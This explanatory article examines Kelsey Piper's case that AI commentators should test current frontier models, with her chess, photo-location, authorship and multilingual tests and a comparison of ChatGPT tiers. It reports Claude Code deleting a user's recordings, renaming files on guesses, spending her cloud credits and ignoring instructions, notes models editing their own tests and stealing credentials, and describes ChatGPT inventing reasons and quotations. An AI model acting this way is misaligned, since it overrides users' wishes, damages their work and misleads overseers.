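# Kelsey Piper's argument that AI commentators should test current paid frontier models themselves

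## What does Kelsey Piper ask of people who write about AI?

Kelsey Piper is an American journalist who writes about artificial intelligence. She worked for years at Vox's Future Perfect section and now writes for The Argument, a Substack magazine edited by Jerusalem Demsas. She complains that many commentators tell the public what AI can and cannot do without having looked at what it does now. They rely on models that companies have since replaced, studies of those models, or a definition of what a language model is. She wants them to use the current systems, though not to write their columns. The Argument's house rules, given in *Yeah, this is going to suck*, forbid AI-written articles but encourage staff to use AI for data analysis, research and preliminary fact-checking.

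### Terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models available at a given date. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023, but according to Piper, a model of the same ability cost about a thousandth as much to run in the spring of 2026.

Chatbot companies usually give paying subscribers stronger models, higher limits or more tools than free users. Vonk (2026) compared five assistants in *Which AI assistant?* and found that free users mostly get a small, fast model, with limited use of a larger one that reasons better. They also get a smaller context window, the amount of text a model can hold in one conversation. On ChatGPT, the window held about twelve pages of input on the free tier, forty on a paid plan and 250 on the most expensive one. File uploads, memory across chats and connections to a user's email also vary, with Claude offering free users the most and ChatGPT the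 least. The number of messages is no longer the main limit. According to *ChatGPT*, Bonifacic's (2026) guide to the service's free offerings, people could send it unlimited text messages by August 2026.

An agent is a model set up to carry out a task over many steps, for example by running commands and editing files. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are agents. Using one can feel quite different from chatting. Briefly's *The Post-Chatbot Era Has Begun* describes running Claude Code from the terminal, the text window where programmers type commands, and warns that such tools can be intimidating to set up.

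Every chatbot starts out as a base model, trained only to predict the next piece of text (a "token", meaning a word or part of one). Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. According to an OpenAI passage that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog, the company first fine-tunes the base model on ideal responses, some written by people and some by existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI rates them using various reward signals, and the company updates the model to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. Piper and her opponents disagree partly about how much difference post-training makes.

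### The argument in steps

Piper's columns imply the argument more often than they state it. Laid out in order, it runs like this:

1. What AI models can do changes within months.
2. Many people who pronounce on AI rely on old models, old studies or definitions.
3. Using current systems corrects the errors that result.
4. Anyone who tells the public what AI can do has a duty to find out.

Conclusion: anyone who tells the public what AI can do should use the current systems.

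Premises 1 to 3 are claims of fact, and no quantity of facts yields a "should" without something like premise 4.

Piper supports premise 1, on the pace of change, most fully in *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot*, her late April 2026 column in The Argument about the technology writer Ed Zitron. Zitron wrote in the summer of 2024 that generative AI "is peaking, if it hasn't already peaked". Piper replies that by almost every metric AI progressed much faster from 2024 to 2026 than from 2022 to 2024, while the price of any given level of ability collapsed. In 2024 she too thought it plausible that AI would go the way of the dot-com boom, since GPT-4 was tantalizing mostly for what it suggested might come later. She objects that Zitron has kept his conclusion even though the facts have changed.

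A comparison across two years shows fast change, but not quite change within months. One of Piper's own tests is better evidence of that. For some time, she had shown models a chess position and falsely claimed that it contained a mate in one move. *Question the Premise* (2025) recounts that she revealed the trick in April 2025 because a new OpenAI model had finally detected the false claim. A columnist who had written a month earlier that no model could do this would have been right at the time but wrong soon after.

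### Judging AI by dislike or by definition

Premise 2 is about where commentators get their views, which Piper explains in more than one way. In her 10 December column *Looking back at a year of AI cope and progress*, Piper (2025) attributes bad predictions to dislike of AI. Reviewing people's predictions for 2025, she was struck by how badly the "predictions-from-vibes" had done. She writes that hating AI is reasonable, but "it makes you really bad at predicting it", because people who dislike the technology assume that it must be incompetent or useless.

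Piper is nearly as critical of people who like technology and therefore expect AI to make everyone richer without disruption. She answers both camps with a *Financial Times* chart based on an analysis by the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas. One line shows output per person reaching about ten times its present level by 2034, another shows it falling to zero because humanity is extinct, and the last shows it continuing on its old trend. Piper finds the chart almost comically unhelpful as a forecast, but still more honest than reasoning from one's feelings.

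Only the opening of Piper's column is free to read. In it she judges the 2025 predictions without going through them, so her verdict is little more than testimony for premise 2. The verdict also doesn't lead to her conclusion by itself, because someone who mistakes "I hate this" for "this doesn't work" could keep doing so through a year of daily use.

Her column on Tyler Austin Harper comes much closer to the rule. In June 2025 Harper argued in *The Atlantic* that AI is a con because language models understand nothing and write by making statistical guesses about the next word. Piper answered in The Argument with *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, whose subtitle ends "Tyler Austin Harper, please download Claude Code". The column dates from the first eight weeks of 2026, since Piper refers in it to the new year and the blogger Scott Alexander had taken up the dispute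 by 26 February in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. He argues that next-token prediction describes how a model learned, not how it thinks.

Piper accuses Harper of "highbrow misinformation", a term Joseph Heath coined in 2025 for certain misleading claims about climate change that circulate among well-informed readers of respected publications. Such claims are rarely outright false. The accurate statement often appears deep in the text, but the writer frames it so that most readers will misunderstand it. Piper thinks "AI only predicts the next word" misleads in the same way. Predicting the next word is a real stage of training, and a journalist can find credentialed people to quote on it, but readers come away believing that nothing else happens, and so that neither Silicon Valley's hopes nor the warnings about AI deserve attention. She thinks the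 phrase "stochastic parrot", for a system that only recombines the text it was trained on, has a similar effect. She adds that Harper's article is also misinformation of the ordinary kind, with several plain technical errors.

She supports the charge with a demonstration. She ran GPT-2, an early OpenAI base model, on her laptop and typed "who was the president in 1880". GPT-2 continued the sentence with invented political history instead of answering, because in ordinary text a fragment like that is usually followed by more about the person, not a name. When she added a request to answer in iambic pentameter, GPT-2 continued with a story about a Mrs. Taylor who buried an old question among some documents. Claude, given the instruction, attempted a poem, though it was a poor one and Claude later said the first line didn't scan. A chatbot can even produce unlikely text on request. Piper concludes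 that a modern model can predict text but shouldn't be defined as a text predictor, and that almost all of its intelligent behavior comes from the work done after the base model is finished.

The demonstration does not fully support that last claim. GPT-2 came out in 2019 and is, as Piper says, a very weak text predictor, so the gap between it and Claude reflects years of growth in size and training data as well as post-training. She does show that continuing a text is different from answering a question, and that a reader who pictures ChatGPT as only continuing text misunderstands it. One commenter on the column objected that a chatbot's base model already contains nearly all of its information.

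The other half of her case against Harper concerns what the systems do, and it uses premise 3. Claude Code found and installed GPT-2 for her within five minutes while it was modifying a video game in another tab. Her rule of thumb, drawn from experiences like this, is that the best way to predict what Claude will do on almost any computer task is to expect what a very smart, very motivated human would do. The rule may be too generous, but a writer can check it by giving Claude tasks and watching what it does, which nobody can do with the claim that a model does not "really" understand.

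In Piper's experience, how seriously people take AI depends "more than anything" on whether their daily work has required or at least enabled them to use it. She says socialists mostly think AI is meaningless hype, except the ones with data-analysis jobs. Journalists and sociologists are mostly scornful, while economists, analysts and programmers are mostly impressed, because they have watched it do things they knew to be hard.

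If that is right, using AI changes minds, as premise 3 requires. But it is an impression rather than a survey, and the pattern may have another explanation. Programmers may be impressed because AI is especially good at programming, in which case their enthusiasm is evidence about their field as much as about the value of trying things. Piper partly concedes this when she explains that journalists go wrong because they are selected for extraordinary writing ability, and AI does not yet write as well as the best of them. A columnist who tests a frontier model by asking it for a column will therefore be unimpressed, however new the model is. So premise 3 needs to specify, as Piper does not, that the use includes tasks other than the one the tester excels at.

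### Old studies and a journalist's duty

Piper states premise 4 most plainly in her column on Zitron, whose newsletter reportedly has 80,000 subscribers and who has argued since March 2024 that AI is a financial bubble. He complains about people who say that agents can carry out tasks independently: "What tasks, exactly? Who knows!" Piper answers that a great many people could tell him, and that finding out is his "journalistic responsibility". She says she regularly tests agents on jobs that range from reproducing academic papers to working out which soccer club practices at the local recreation center. She writes that it is not clear to her whether Zitron does the same. She seems to suspect that he doesn't, but she offers no evidence that he has never tried.

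Piper also objects that Zitron cites "2024 and 2025 studies of much weaker AIs" because he cannot use contemporary data to dispute that AI makes programmers more productive. This is the most concrete form of premise 2, and it is a fair objection if premise 1 holds, since we can learn little about a current model from even a careful study of a predecessor that few people still use. But Piper does not cite a 2026 study of programmers that found larger gains. She points to the money that people and companies now pay, and to her own experience. Both are some evidence, but neither measures how much faster a programmer works, as a productivity study would.

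Much of the column is about whether OpenAI and Anthropic can pay their bills. On that question, Piper tells Zitron to argue from revenue and costs, not from silly answers by chatbots or silly remarks by executives. Her example of how to do this is an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, which found that OpenAI made money from serving GPT-5 but not enough to recover the costs of training it before the next generation replaced it. Nobody could have learned this by using Claude Code. The duty to test current models therefore applies to claims about what AI can do. It applies to arguments that AI is a bubble only when they depend on such a claim, as Zitron's does when he says that AI "isn't actually doing very much".

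Piper wants writers to use AI so that what they say about it is true. Yglesias (2026), in *Journalists should use A.I. more*, makes a different argument, that journalists should adopt AI in their work because higher productivity is good. A columnist could satisfy Piper by testing an agent thoroughly and then never using it for work, although premise 1 implies that the columnist would soon need to test again.

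### Current models or paid models?

In the columns on Harper and Zitron, Piper contrasts old models with new ones, and base models with agents, but never a free tier with a paid one. Others often state the rule as a warning against judging AI by the free version. The closest she comes to this is telling Zitron that she pays $100 a month for Claude because it gives her comfortably more than that in economic value. She says this to show that AI has real customers, not to disqualify critics who have no subscription.

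Following Piper's advice usually costs money. According to the article on Briefly, agentic tools such as Claude Code and Codex, unlike ChatGPT, typically have no free version. A critic who took the subtitle of the Harper column literally would therefore probably have to pay, but only because of how companies price their agents. If a company gave its best agent away, Piper's argument would not require anyone to buy a subscription.

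Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about the uses of AI, made the version of the argument about price before Piper's columns appeared, in a December 2023 remark that Willison (2023) posted. When Mollick asked audiences who had used the free version of ChatGPT, almost every hand went up. When he asked about GPT-4, then the stronger model, almost none did. He increasingly thought that OpenAI's decision "to make the 'bad' AI free" was causing people to miss why a minority who used advanced systems thought AI was such a huge deal. A show of hands is rough evidence of what people had used, and Mollick's explanation for why they were unimpressed is a guess. But his remark already contained the main elements of premises 2 and 3, that people judge AI by the model they happen to have used and that a better one would change their minds. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has since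 drawn a similar contrast between OpenAI's free voice mode and its highest-tier Codex model, in a post that Willison also quoted.

### Better skepticism

Near the end of the Harper column, Piper writes that people can admit AI does more than predict the next word without being a "booster". She says there are reasons to expect little effect on the labor market, and reasons to expect AI to wipe out most white-collar work within five years. She says readers who oppose AI should understand it so that they can oppose it better.

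She closes the Zitron column by saying that AI companies are run by people who are "not very trustworthy" and who often oversell their products. She does not want less skepticism about AI, but she writes that "we desperately need better skepticism" and suggests some to Zitron. He could accept that people pay for coding agents because the agents are useful, then ask whether coding alone is a large enough market to justify all the data centers the companies plan. She thinks it probably isn't if AI stops improving. He could also ask whether OpenAI and Anthropic are each waiting for the other to run out of money. A blogger who found her frustration with Zitron "entirely earned" objected, in *Ed Zitron Is Not an A.I. Skeptic*, only that she still treated him as a skeptic.

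Piper sometimes takes the skeptic's side. The notice above the Zitron column advertised a public debate between her and Demsas in San Francisco on 13 May 2026, on whether AI is really changing how science gets done or is a very expensive illusion. "I'm bullish; she's skeptical," Demsas wrote. In *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, published on 8 September, Piper (2026) called for regulation of the leading AI labs, which intend to hand more and more of the work of building AI to AI itself. Her alarm starts from what the models can already do, such as stealing user credentials and editing the tests meant to assess them.

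## What did Piper find when she tested the models herself?

Whenever OpenAI, Google or Anthropic releases a model, Piper runs a set of tests on it, including private benchmarks that she reuses each time. SFist's *Writer discovers Claude Opus can identify her from 125 words* (2026) quotes an X post of 17 April 2026 in which she wrote that she has "a bunch of secret AI benchmarks I only reveal when they fall". Secrecy helps because companies train models on text from the internet, so the answers to a published test may be in a model's training data. But readers hear about a test only once a model has passed it, so they don't learn how many of her tests the models still fail.

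### A chess position with no mate

In April 2025, o4-mini-high, a small OpenAI reasoning model set to think for longer, detected Piper's chess trick. She had shown it a complex midgame position with no mate in one, and it apparently spent about seven minutes on it.

Piper invented the test because she thought it showed the core of what AI could and couldn't do. In the thread that *Question the Premise* quotes, she wrote, "An AI that can't question its premises will always be limited", and she said the same of an AI that doubles down on its wrong answers. People who ask for help are often mistaken about their own problem. If a programmer blames the wrong file for a bug, an assistant that believes the programmer will try to fix the wrong file.

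An ordinary chess benchmark cannot measure whether a model will doubt the question. In Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025), every position has a single best move, as judged by the chess engine Stockfish, and a model scores by finding it, so doubting the question never helps. Epoch's benchmark does show how well a model plays, whereas a failure on Piper's test is ambiguous, since the model may have believed her or misread the board. Much stronger models have since replaced o4-mini-high, and the result now matters mainly as a record of when models began to overcome this weakness.

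### A photograph of a beach

In the same month, Piper gave OpenAI's o3 a photograph of a beach and asked where it was. The model correctly named Marina State Beach in Monterey, California. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*, o3 explained its answer with details like the color of the sand and the gray sky, which seemed too little to identify the beach. Commenters suspected that it had read hidden data in the image file or traced her internet address.

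Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, tried to rule this out. He stripped the hidden data from his own pictures, mirrored them and gave them to o3 with a very long prompt that Piper had written. The model recognized a patch of rocks in Nepal and placed a featureless plain about 110 miles from its true position. But it put a Michigan house in Minnesota and guessed Ohio for a college dorm room in California. After reading other people's attempts, Alexander wrote in *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr* that he thought the best rule of thumb was that o3 did well on places that tourists often photograph, which include Piper's beach.

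Piper believed that her prompt significantly improved o3's performance. After each mistake, she had asked o3 how it could have avoided the error and added its answer to the prompt. Nobody seems to have tested the prompt properly until 2026, when Goedecke, in *The famous o3 "GeoGuessr" prompt did not work*, ran o3 on 200 images with her prompt and again with a basic one. The median error was 102 kilometers with Piper's prompt and 83 without it. The ability she had found was real, but her prompt did not improve it. Goedecke's test took about six hours and cost about $15.

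He also tried two much newer OpenAI models. The median error was 163 kilometers for GPT-5.4 and 157 for GPT-5.5, both far worse than o3's. Newer models aren't better at everything, and a columnist who tested only GPT-5.5 would have underestimated what AI could already do a year earlier.

### Guessing the author of an unpublished text

The benchmark that fell in April 2026 was one in which Piper pasted in about 1,000 words of her own unpublished writing and asked who the author was. Models generally gave wrong but flattering answers. Then Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, which got it right. Piper, in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, reports what happened when she tried shorter and stranger texts:

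| Unpublished text | Claude Opus 4.7 | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a political column (125 words) | Piper | Matthew Yglesias | Scott Alexander |
| School progress report | Piper | Freddie deBoer | Duncan Sabien |
| Movie review | Piper | Piper | Ursula Vernon |
| Fantasy novel (about 500 words) | Piper | K.J. Parker | not reported |
| College application essay, 15 years old | Piper | Piper | not reported |

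To guard against leaks, Piper used incognito mode with the memory feature off, had a friend repeat the test on his computer, and ran it again through the API, which lets programmers send requests directly to a model. The results were the same. Only a week earlier, the previous version, Opus 4.6, had attributed the movie review to Elizabeth Sandifer. This is good evidence for Piper's premise that models' abilities change within months.

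Claude explained its choices badly. Piper was reviewing Ernst Lubitsch's *To Be or Not to Be*, and Claude told her that the film is famously loved by effective altruists, members of a philanthropic movement she has often written about. Piper doubts that it is. She thinks the model picks up on tics in her prose that neither it nor she can describe, then makes up a reason.

Piper concludes that AI can probably now unmask any anonymous writer who has also published a lot under a real name, unless the writer has carefully disguised their style for years. It could not identify friends of hers who publish little. But when she pasted in one friend's messages from a private Discord channel, Claude named two other members, including Piper herself.

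That wrong guess suggests a weakness in the test. All five texts in the table were Piper's own, so a model that answered "Kelsey Piper" for any prose of this kind would have got them all right. Mills makes much the same objection in *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous*, arguing that Piper is famous within a niche and epitomizes its style, so hers is the natural name to guess.

But Claude can identify other people too. FlowingData's *Writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026) reports that the *Washington Post* columnist Megan McArdle gave Claude the opening of an unpublished science fiction novel, and it recognized her after 1,132 words. The LessWrong post *Claude knows who you are* reports that Opus 4.7 identified a blogger called PhilH from a long extract, but not from much shorter ones. So 125 words is probably enough only for someone as prolific and distinctive as Piper.

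### The same questions in six languages

Piper ran her most systematic test earlier, in October 2025. For *Do AIs think differently in different languages?*, Piper (2025) took 15 questions based on the World Values Survey, an international poll about people's beliefs, and paid translators to put them into French, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese. She asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp each question three times in each language, including English, for a total of 810 answers. The repeats mattered because a model's answers can vary substantially even within one language.

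Piper had expected the answers to vary by language, but they mostly did not. All three models gave secular, liberal replies in every language, and all told a woman whose husband had hit her that it was not her fault. One exception was DeepSeek, which encouraged a would-be protester in English but reliably tried to dissuade them in Chinese.

Piper had sent most of the questions through the API, but she typed a few into a chat window out of curiosity. There she could see Claude reasoning in English before translating its answer. If the other models do the same, she thought, that would explain why the answers were so uniform.

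Piper complained that many earlier papers on the subject had tested models several years out of date. Her own choice was not entirely current either, since OpenAI had released GPT-5 that August. A follow-up from March 2026, *Do frontier LLMs still express different values in different languages?*, used GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 and did find shifts between languages. For example, both models gave homosexuality relatively high scores when prompted in Chinese. The follow-up had the models give scores from 0 to 100, which may show differences that are missed when a model only agrees or disagrees.

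### What post-training did to one question

Piper already knew roughly how GPT-2 would handle a question when she showed readers of her column on Harper an example. She wanted them to see what a model is like before post-training, but base models had become hard to find. OpenAI had closed the web page where it used to offer some, and other services required a credit card. So she asked Claude for a base model that would run on her laptop without much trouble, and had it install GPT-2.

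GPT-2 answered Piper's question about the president in 1880 by inventing a history in which a president resigned "under fire" and was elected to Congress in 1887. GPT-2 is a base model, the product of the first stage of training. It estimates how likely each possible token is to come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats.

The next step is fine-tuning on ideal responses, which Piper calls instruction tuning. The model still predicts tokens, but now an answer is likely to follow a question. The model also learns to carry out an instruction such as "answer in iambic pentameter" rather than continue it. Claude's poem began "In eighteen eighty, Rutherford B. Hayes", which names the right president. Piper points out that the internet probably contains few or no examples of history questions answered in iambic pentameter.

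Companies then use reinforcement learning to reward accuracy and answers that satisfy the user, and to train the model to refuse requests that would embarrass the company. Piper illustrated this by telling GPT-2 to say something incredibly racist. It continued with a muddled complaint about people who use the word "racist", neither obeying nor refusing. The Argument explains that a base model can't refuse an instruction because it can't recognize one.

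### Errands, a video game mod and a phonics game

Most of Piper's testing is closer to ordinary use. In the Zitron column, she lists five kinds of task she gives Claude. Two are reproducing papers and identifying the soccer club (and finding out how to register her son). The other three are putting her coding projects online for friends to see, working out which books in a set the school library lacks and where they are cheapest, and designing robot-themed handwriting exercises for a kindergartner who mixes up the sizes of his letters.

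She does not say how well Claude did at any of this, or which papers it reproduced. *Claude Code*, a January 2026 article from *The Atlantic*, describes a better-documented case. Andrew Hall, a political scientist at Stanford, gave Claude Code the raw data from his old paper on mail-in voting, and in roughly an hour it replicated his findings and wrote a new paper. A doctoral student at UCLA audited the result, and Hall and the student judged that it contained only a few minor errors.

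Piper writes that Claude added three dozen minor characters to her mod (a player-made modification) for the video game *Pathfinder: Wrath of the Righteous* and rewrote dialogue that had always annoyed her. When the game crashed as she left some caves, she told Claude that a screenshot of the error was on her desktop. It found the file, read the message and changed the code while she got on with her job. She played through the game again, and it worked.

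The phonics game is the most informative of her tests because she describes its failures as fully as its successes. She built it at her parents' house over Christmas 2025, using Claude Code with Opus 4.5. Most phonics apps have dancing animals and bright colors, and in her experience second- and third-graders who can't read are too embarrassed to use them. She gave Claude little instruction beyond asking for something cooler. A day later she had a working website with several hours of material, including spy missions and a level for each English sound. The pictures came from Google's image generator and the voices from ElevenLabs' text-to-speech software. Her own third-grader tested it, and she planned to try it with struggling readers.

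The Argument's *I can't stop yelling at Claude Code* also describes these failures:

- Claude deleted recordings of every English sound, which Piper had emailed a teacher for permission to use, and replaced them with AI-generated sounds that were all subtly wrong.
- It deleted other sounds that she had recorded herself because Claude could find no adequate recording.
- It became convinced that it had mislabeled some files and renamed them. It could not tell the sounds apart, so it went by the sizes of the files.
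- It spent her Google Cloud credits on recording 72 missions in which one voice spoke all the right answers and other voices spoke the wrong ones. A child could have won by listening for the voice.
- It put written instructions at the top of the page for every task, however often she told it not to, in a game for children who couldn't read.

Piper could have avoided some of this. Claude loses much of what a user has told it over a long job, and she admits she should have given it more specific standing instructions. A reader suggested using GitHub, which stores earlier versions of a project, so that she could undo Claude's mistakes.

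Even so, Piper estimates, without having counted, that 99% of the work was great. She adds that she did not spend 99% of her time marveling at it. When something worked, she moved straight on, but each time Claude shuffled the audio files, she needed a really long time to repair them. Suppose 99 pieces of work take a minute each to approve and the hundredth takes two hours to fix. The failure then takes up more than half of the user's time, even though the model would score 99% on a benchmark that marked each piece right or wrong.

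The project eventually made Piper want to use Claude more. She had bought the $100-a-month plan for the holidays and intended to return to her usual $20 plan afterwards, but by late April 2026, according to The Argument, she was paying $100 again.

Piper was also yelling at Claude Code. She writes that no earlier AI system had maddened her like this, because none had been good enough for her to rely on. Nobody gets angry at a toddler for getting a multiplication problem wrong, since it is impressive that the toddler tried. But Claude Code had begun to seem almost like an employee, and when it shuffled the files yet again, she scolded it in a way she would never have scolded a person. She was ashamed and apologized to Claude, though she did not know whether it cared.

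## Do free and older models give a misleading picture of AI?

Piper used Claude Code on a $100-a-month plan, but most people pay nothing for AI, so if the free versions give a misleading picture of it, most users have that picture. Only about 3% of American households were paying for AI in February 2026, judging by Bank of America customers' transactions reported in New England Public Media's *What do you actually get when you pay for AI?* (2026). OpenAI had about 50 million subscribers that June. In August, the Japanese version of an OpenAI product announcement, *ChatGPT の GPT‑5.6 Sol を改善し、無料ユーザーの利用機会を拡大* (2026), said that a billion people used ChatGPT every week, which means roughly one user in twenty paid. Claude had the highest share of paying users, at 13%, according to Sensor Tower figures quoted in *AI’s free-for-all era may be coming to an end* (Nolan, 2026). Some other people have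 accounts paid for by an employer or university.

### Is the free version a year behind?

Matt Shumer, who runs a company that sells an AI writing assistant, thinks free and older models give a misleading picture of AI. In February 2026 he published an essay on X called *Something Big Is Happening*, which had 65 million views two days later, according to *"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole*. He compared judging AI by free ChatGPT to judging smartphones by a flip phone, and wrote that the free version was "over a year behind what paying users have access to".

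Jared Newman called this "provably false" in Fast Company's *In defense of not paying for AI* (2026). He wrote that readers could learn a lot about the state of AI without paying, and that a subscription made sense only if the free versions frustrated them in some specific way.

Newman was right if "behind" refers to release dates. In the same month, free Claude users had Sonnet 4.5, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic's Claude Gets More Free Features* (2026). That model was less than five months old, and Piper had used it for her six-language test. Free ChatGPT ran GPT-5.2 Instant, according to FreeAcademy's *ChatGPT Free Plan* (2026), a guide for learners. Subscribers had stronger models from the same family, as OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go* explains.

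But a new model can still be weak. Shumer may have meant that free users could do only what paying users could do a year earlier. Checking that would require testing the free models of February 2026 and the paid models of early 2025 on the same tasks. Message limits also gave free users little chance to find out for themselves what the models could do. ChatGPT let them send ten messages every five hours before it switched them to a weaker model, while a $20 subscription allowed up to 1,280 messages a day. One woman told New England Public Media that she used to run out in the middle of something and couldn't continue.

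In August 2026, OpenAI gave free ChatGPT users unlimited text chats, a new default model called GPT-5.6 Luna, and a "Think" button for harder questions (*Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*). Subscribers got a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* objected that free users no longer had any access to OpenAI's frontier reasoning models. Its writer had compared the tiers and found an obvious difference in quality.

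The difference is smaller in OpenAI's own figures, at least on questions of fact. The company tested both models on financial, medical and legal prompts and compared them with the outgoing GPT-5.5 Instant. Answers with at least one factual error were about 62% less common with Luna and 68% less common with Sol, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026). So for every 100 faulty answers from the old model, Luna would give about 38 and Sol about 32.

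On this test, the age of the model mattered far more than its price. The new free model was nearly as accurate as the paid one, so judging ChatGPT by it would have been far less misleading than judging by the older GPT-5.5 Instant. This supports Piper's version of the rule, which is to use current models, over Shumer's, which is to use paid ones. But the test was run internally by the company that sells the subscriptions, and it covered only single answers to questions, not the long tasks that Piper gives to agents.

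### What ChatGPT users got in autumn 2026

In October OpenAI replaced the Luna and Sol models in ordinary chat with GPT-6 versions. A third model, GPT-6 Astra, is stronger than either. This is how the company divided them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits*:

| Plan | Usual model in chat | Access to Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Free and Go (the cheapest paid plan) | GPT-6 Luna | None |
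| Plus ($20 a month) | GPT-6 Sol | In the agents Work and Codex |
| Pro ($100 to $500 a month) | GPT-6 Sol | In Work and Codex, as "GPT-6 Pro" in chat, and in always-on agents |

ChatGPT Work is an agent for office tasks such as making spreadsheets and presentations. TechRepublic's *What Is Free on ChatGPT in 2026?* (2026) describes Plus as expanding access to Work and Codex, which suggests that people on cheaper plans already had limited access to them. OpenAI also has always-on agents, which it calls "dots". Each has its own computer in the cloud and keeps working on a goal between conversations. At launch, OpenAI did not offer them to Pro subscribers in Britain, Switzerland or the European Economic Area, so a columnist in London could not have tested one on a Pro plan then.

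The free and paid tiers therefore differ most in agents, which Piper most wants skeptics to try. Free chat might give a reader a fair idea of how well ChatGPT answers a medical question, but it gives almost no idea of whether an agent can rebuild a website overnight.

Anthropic has made some of Claude's paid features free. Since February 2026, free users have been able to create and edit files in a conversation and connect Claude to other services, according to MacRumors.

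Subscribers face limits too. Barlow (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's GPT-6.2 honeymoon is over* that OpenAI admitted in November that it had made a billing mistake when it launched GPT-6.2, and that after the correction paying users could reach their limits up to 40% faster. At worst, an allowance that used to last ten hours would last about seven. OpenAI was also testing a single allowance for Chat and Work, due to reach Plus subscribers in December, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Paid Subscribers May Hit Usage Limits Sooner*. A writer on the $20 plan who wants to test an agent thoroughly may use up the allowance before finishing.

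### One name for several models

The Decoder's writer thinks that many people miss the difference between the tiers because they assume "ChatGPT is ChatGPT". Ethan Mollick made a similar complaint when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025. By default, ChatGPT sent each question to a stronger or weaker model based on an estimate of how much computing effort it needed. Mollick said that people who asked "GPT-5" a question sometimes got the best AI available and sometimes "one of the worst AIs available", and that the model might even change within a conversation (quoted in Willison, 2025).

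He pointed to rankings by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. GPT-5 ranked first at high effort, but at minimal effort it ranked below GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from that April. Two people could therefore both try GPT-5 and have very different experiences. This gives Shumer's claim some support, because a newly released product can perform worse than an older one, although the two models were released only four months apart, much less than a year.

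Mollick thought that users could avoid the problem only if they paid for the ability to switch models and knew which one to choose. A subscription alone is still not enough, though the choices have changed. "GPT-6" can now mean Luna, Sol or Astra, and Sol has reasoning settings that run from Instant to Extra High. The version in chat also may not be the newest. OpenAI began to offer GPT-6.1 Sol in Work and Codex in late September, but gave subscribers the older GPT-6 Sol when it updated ordinary chat in October.

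Even OpenAI's own pages are inconsistent about which model free users get. Its release notes announced GPT-6 Luna for free users from 8 October, but in late November its *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* still listed GPT-5.6 Luna. So a columnist who writes "I asked ChatGPT" tells readers very little without also giving the model, the reasoning setting, the date and whether it was working as a chatbot or an agent.

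Even the most expensive plan doesn't give access to the frontier, because the leading laboratories have stronger models than the ones they sell. GPT-6.2 arrived in ChatGPT between the end of October and late November, so OpenAI must have had it, or something close to it, while people paying $500 a month were still using GPT-6. Governments can also restrict access. Nolan reports that in June 2026 the US government abruptly cut off foreign access to Anthropic's powerful Mythos-tier models. Writers can follow Piper's rule by testing the best model they can get, but it will often be some way behind the best model that exists.

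### Newer models that guess more

Upgrading doesn't improve everything. In Goedecke's photograph test, for example, o3 did better than newer models. Leading models also differ greatly in whether they admit when they don't know something.

Artificial Analysis uses a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience to measure how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. The rate is a share of the questions the model failed to answer correctly, not of all questions. The firm reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). In October, it reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*.

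GPT-6.2 Astra was the newest of the four and guessed the most. Its guessing rate is different from its overall error rate, since a model that knows more has fewer questions to guess at. But someone who subscribed only to ChatGPT could easily generalize from it and conclude that frontier models bluff, while someone who generalized from Gemini alone could conclude that they had mostly stopped.

### How fast research goes out of date

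Piper complained that papers on language and AI had tested models several years out of date, and she objected to Zitron's use of older studies for the same reason. OpenAI replaced the default model in ChatGPT's free tier at least three times between February and October 2026, from GPT-5.2 Instant to GPT-5.5 Instant, then to GPT-5.6 Luna in August and GPT-6 Luna in October. A paper published that October using tests of free ChatGPT from February would already be out of date.

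Eight months is not an unusual delay. Even a company that publishes its own work can take most of that time. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans about AI in November and December 2025 and released the first results the following June. Such a delay probably matters less for a survey of hopes and fears than for a test of what a model can do, which goes out of date quickly.

Because of this delay, old research is most likely to mislead when a writer uses it to show what AI can't do. A 2024 study's finding that a model couldn't do something may have been out of date by the time it was published. Findings about what a model could do are more likely to hold, because today's models can probably do it too, although o3's skill with photographs is an exception.

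### Testing what most people use

A writer may have good reason not to choose the best model. Laura Preston spent several weeks getting her news from ChatGPT for the Columbia Journalism Review's *Study Guide Supremacy* (2025). She chose GPT-4o in February 2025 because it came with a free account and, she gathered, was the version most people were using. She paid $20 only to be able to ask unlimited questions.

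She asked ChatGPT whether *The New York Times* had covered an Iowa bill that removed gender identity from the state's civil rights protections. ChatGPT said no, although the story was at the top of the paper's US news page. When she asked why the paper hadn't covered the bill, ChatGPT invented reasons, such as the paper's supposed lack of interest in politically insignificant states. It apologized once she told it that the article existed.

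Two men who were starting a cryptocurrency fund scoffed when she told them she was using GPT-4o. They considered it archaic and said that GPT-4.5, then available as a preview, would be much more impressive. She asked GPT-4.5 for quotations from the lawyers of Mahmoud Khalil, a Palestinian activist whom immigration officers had arrested. It attributed one quotation to a *Guardian* article that did not contain it, and made another by joining the words of two lawyers who had spoken on different days.

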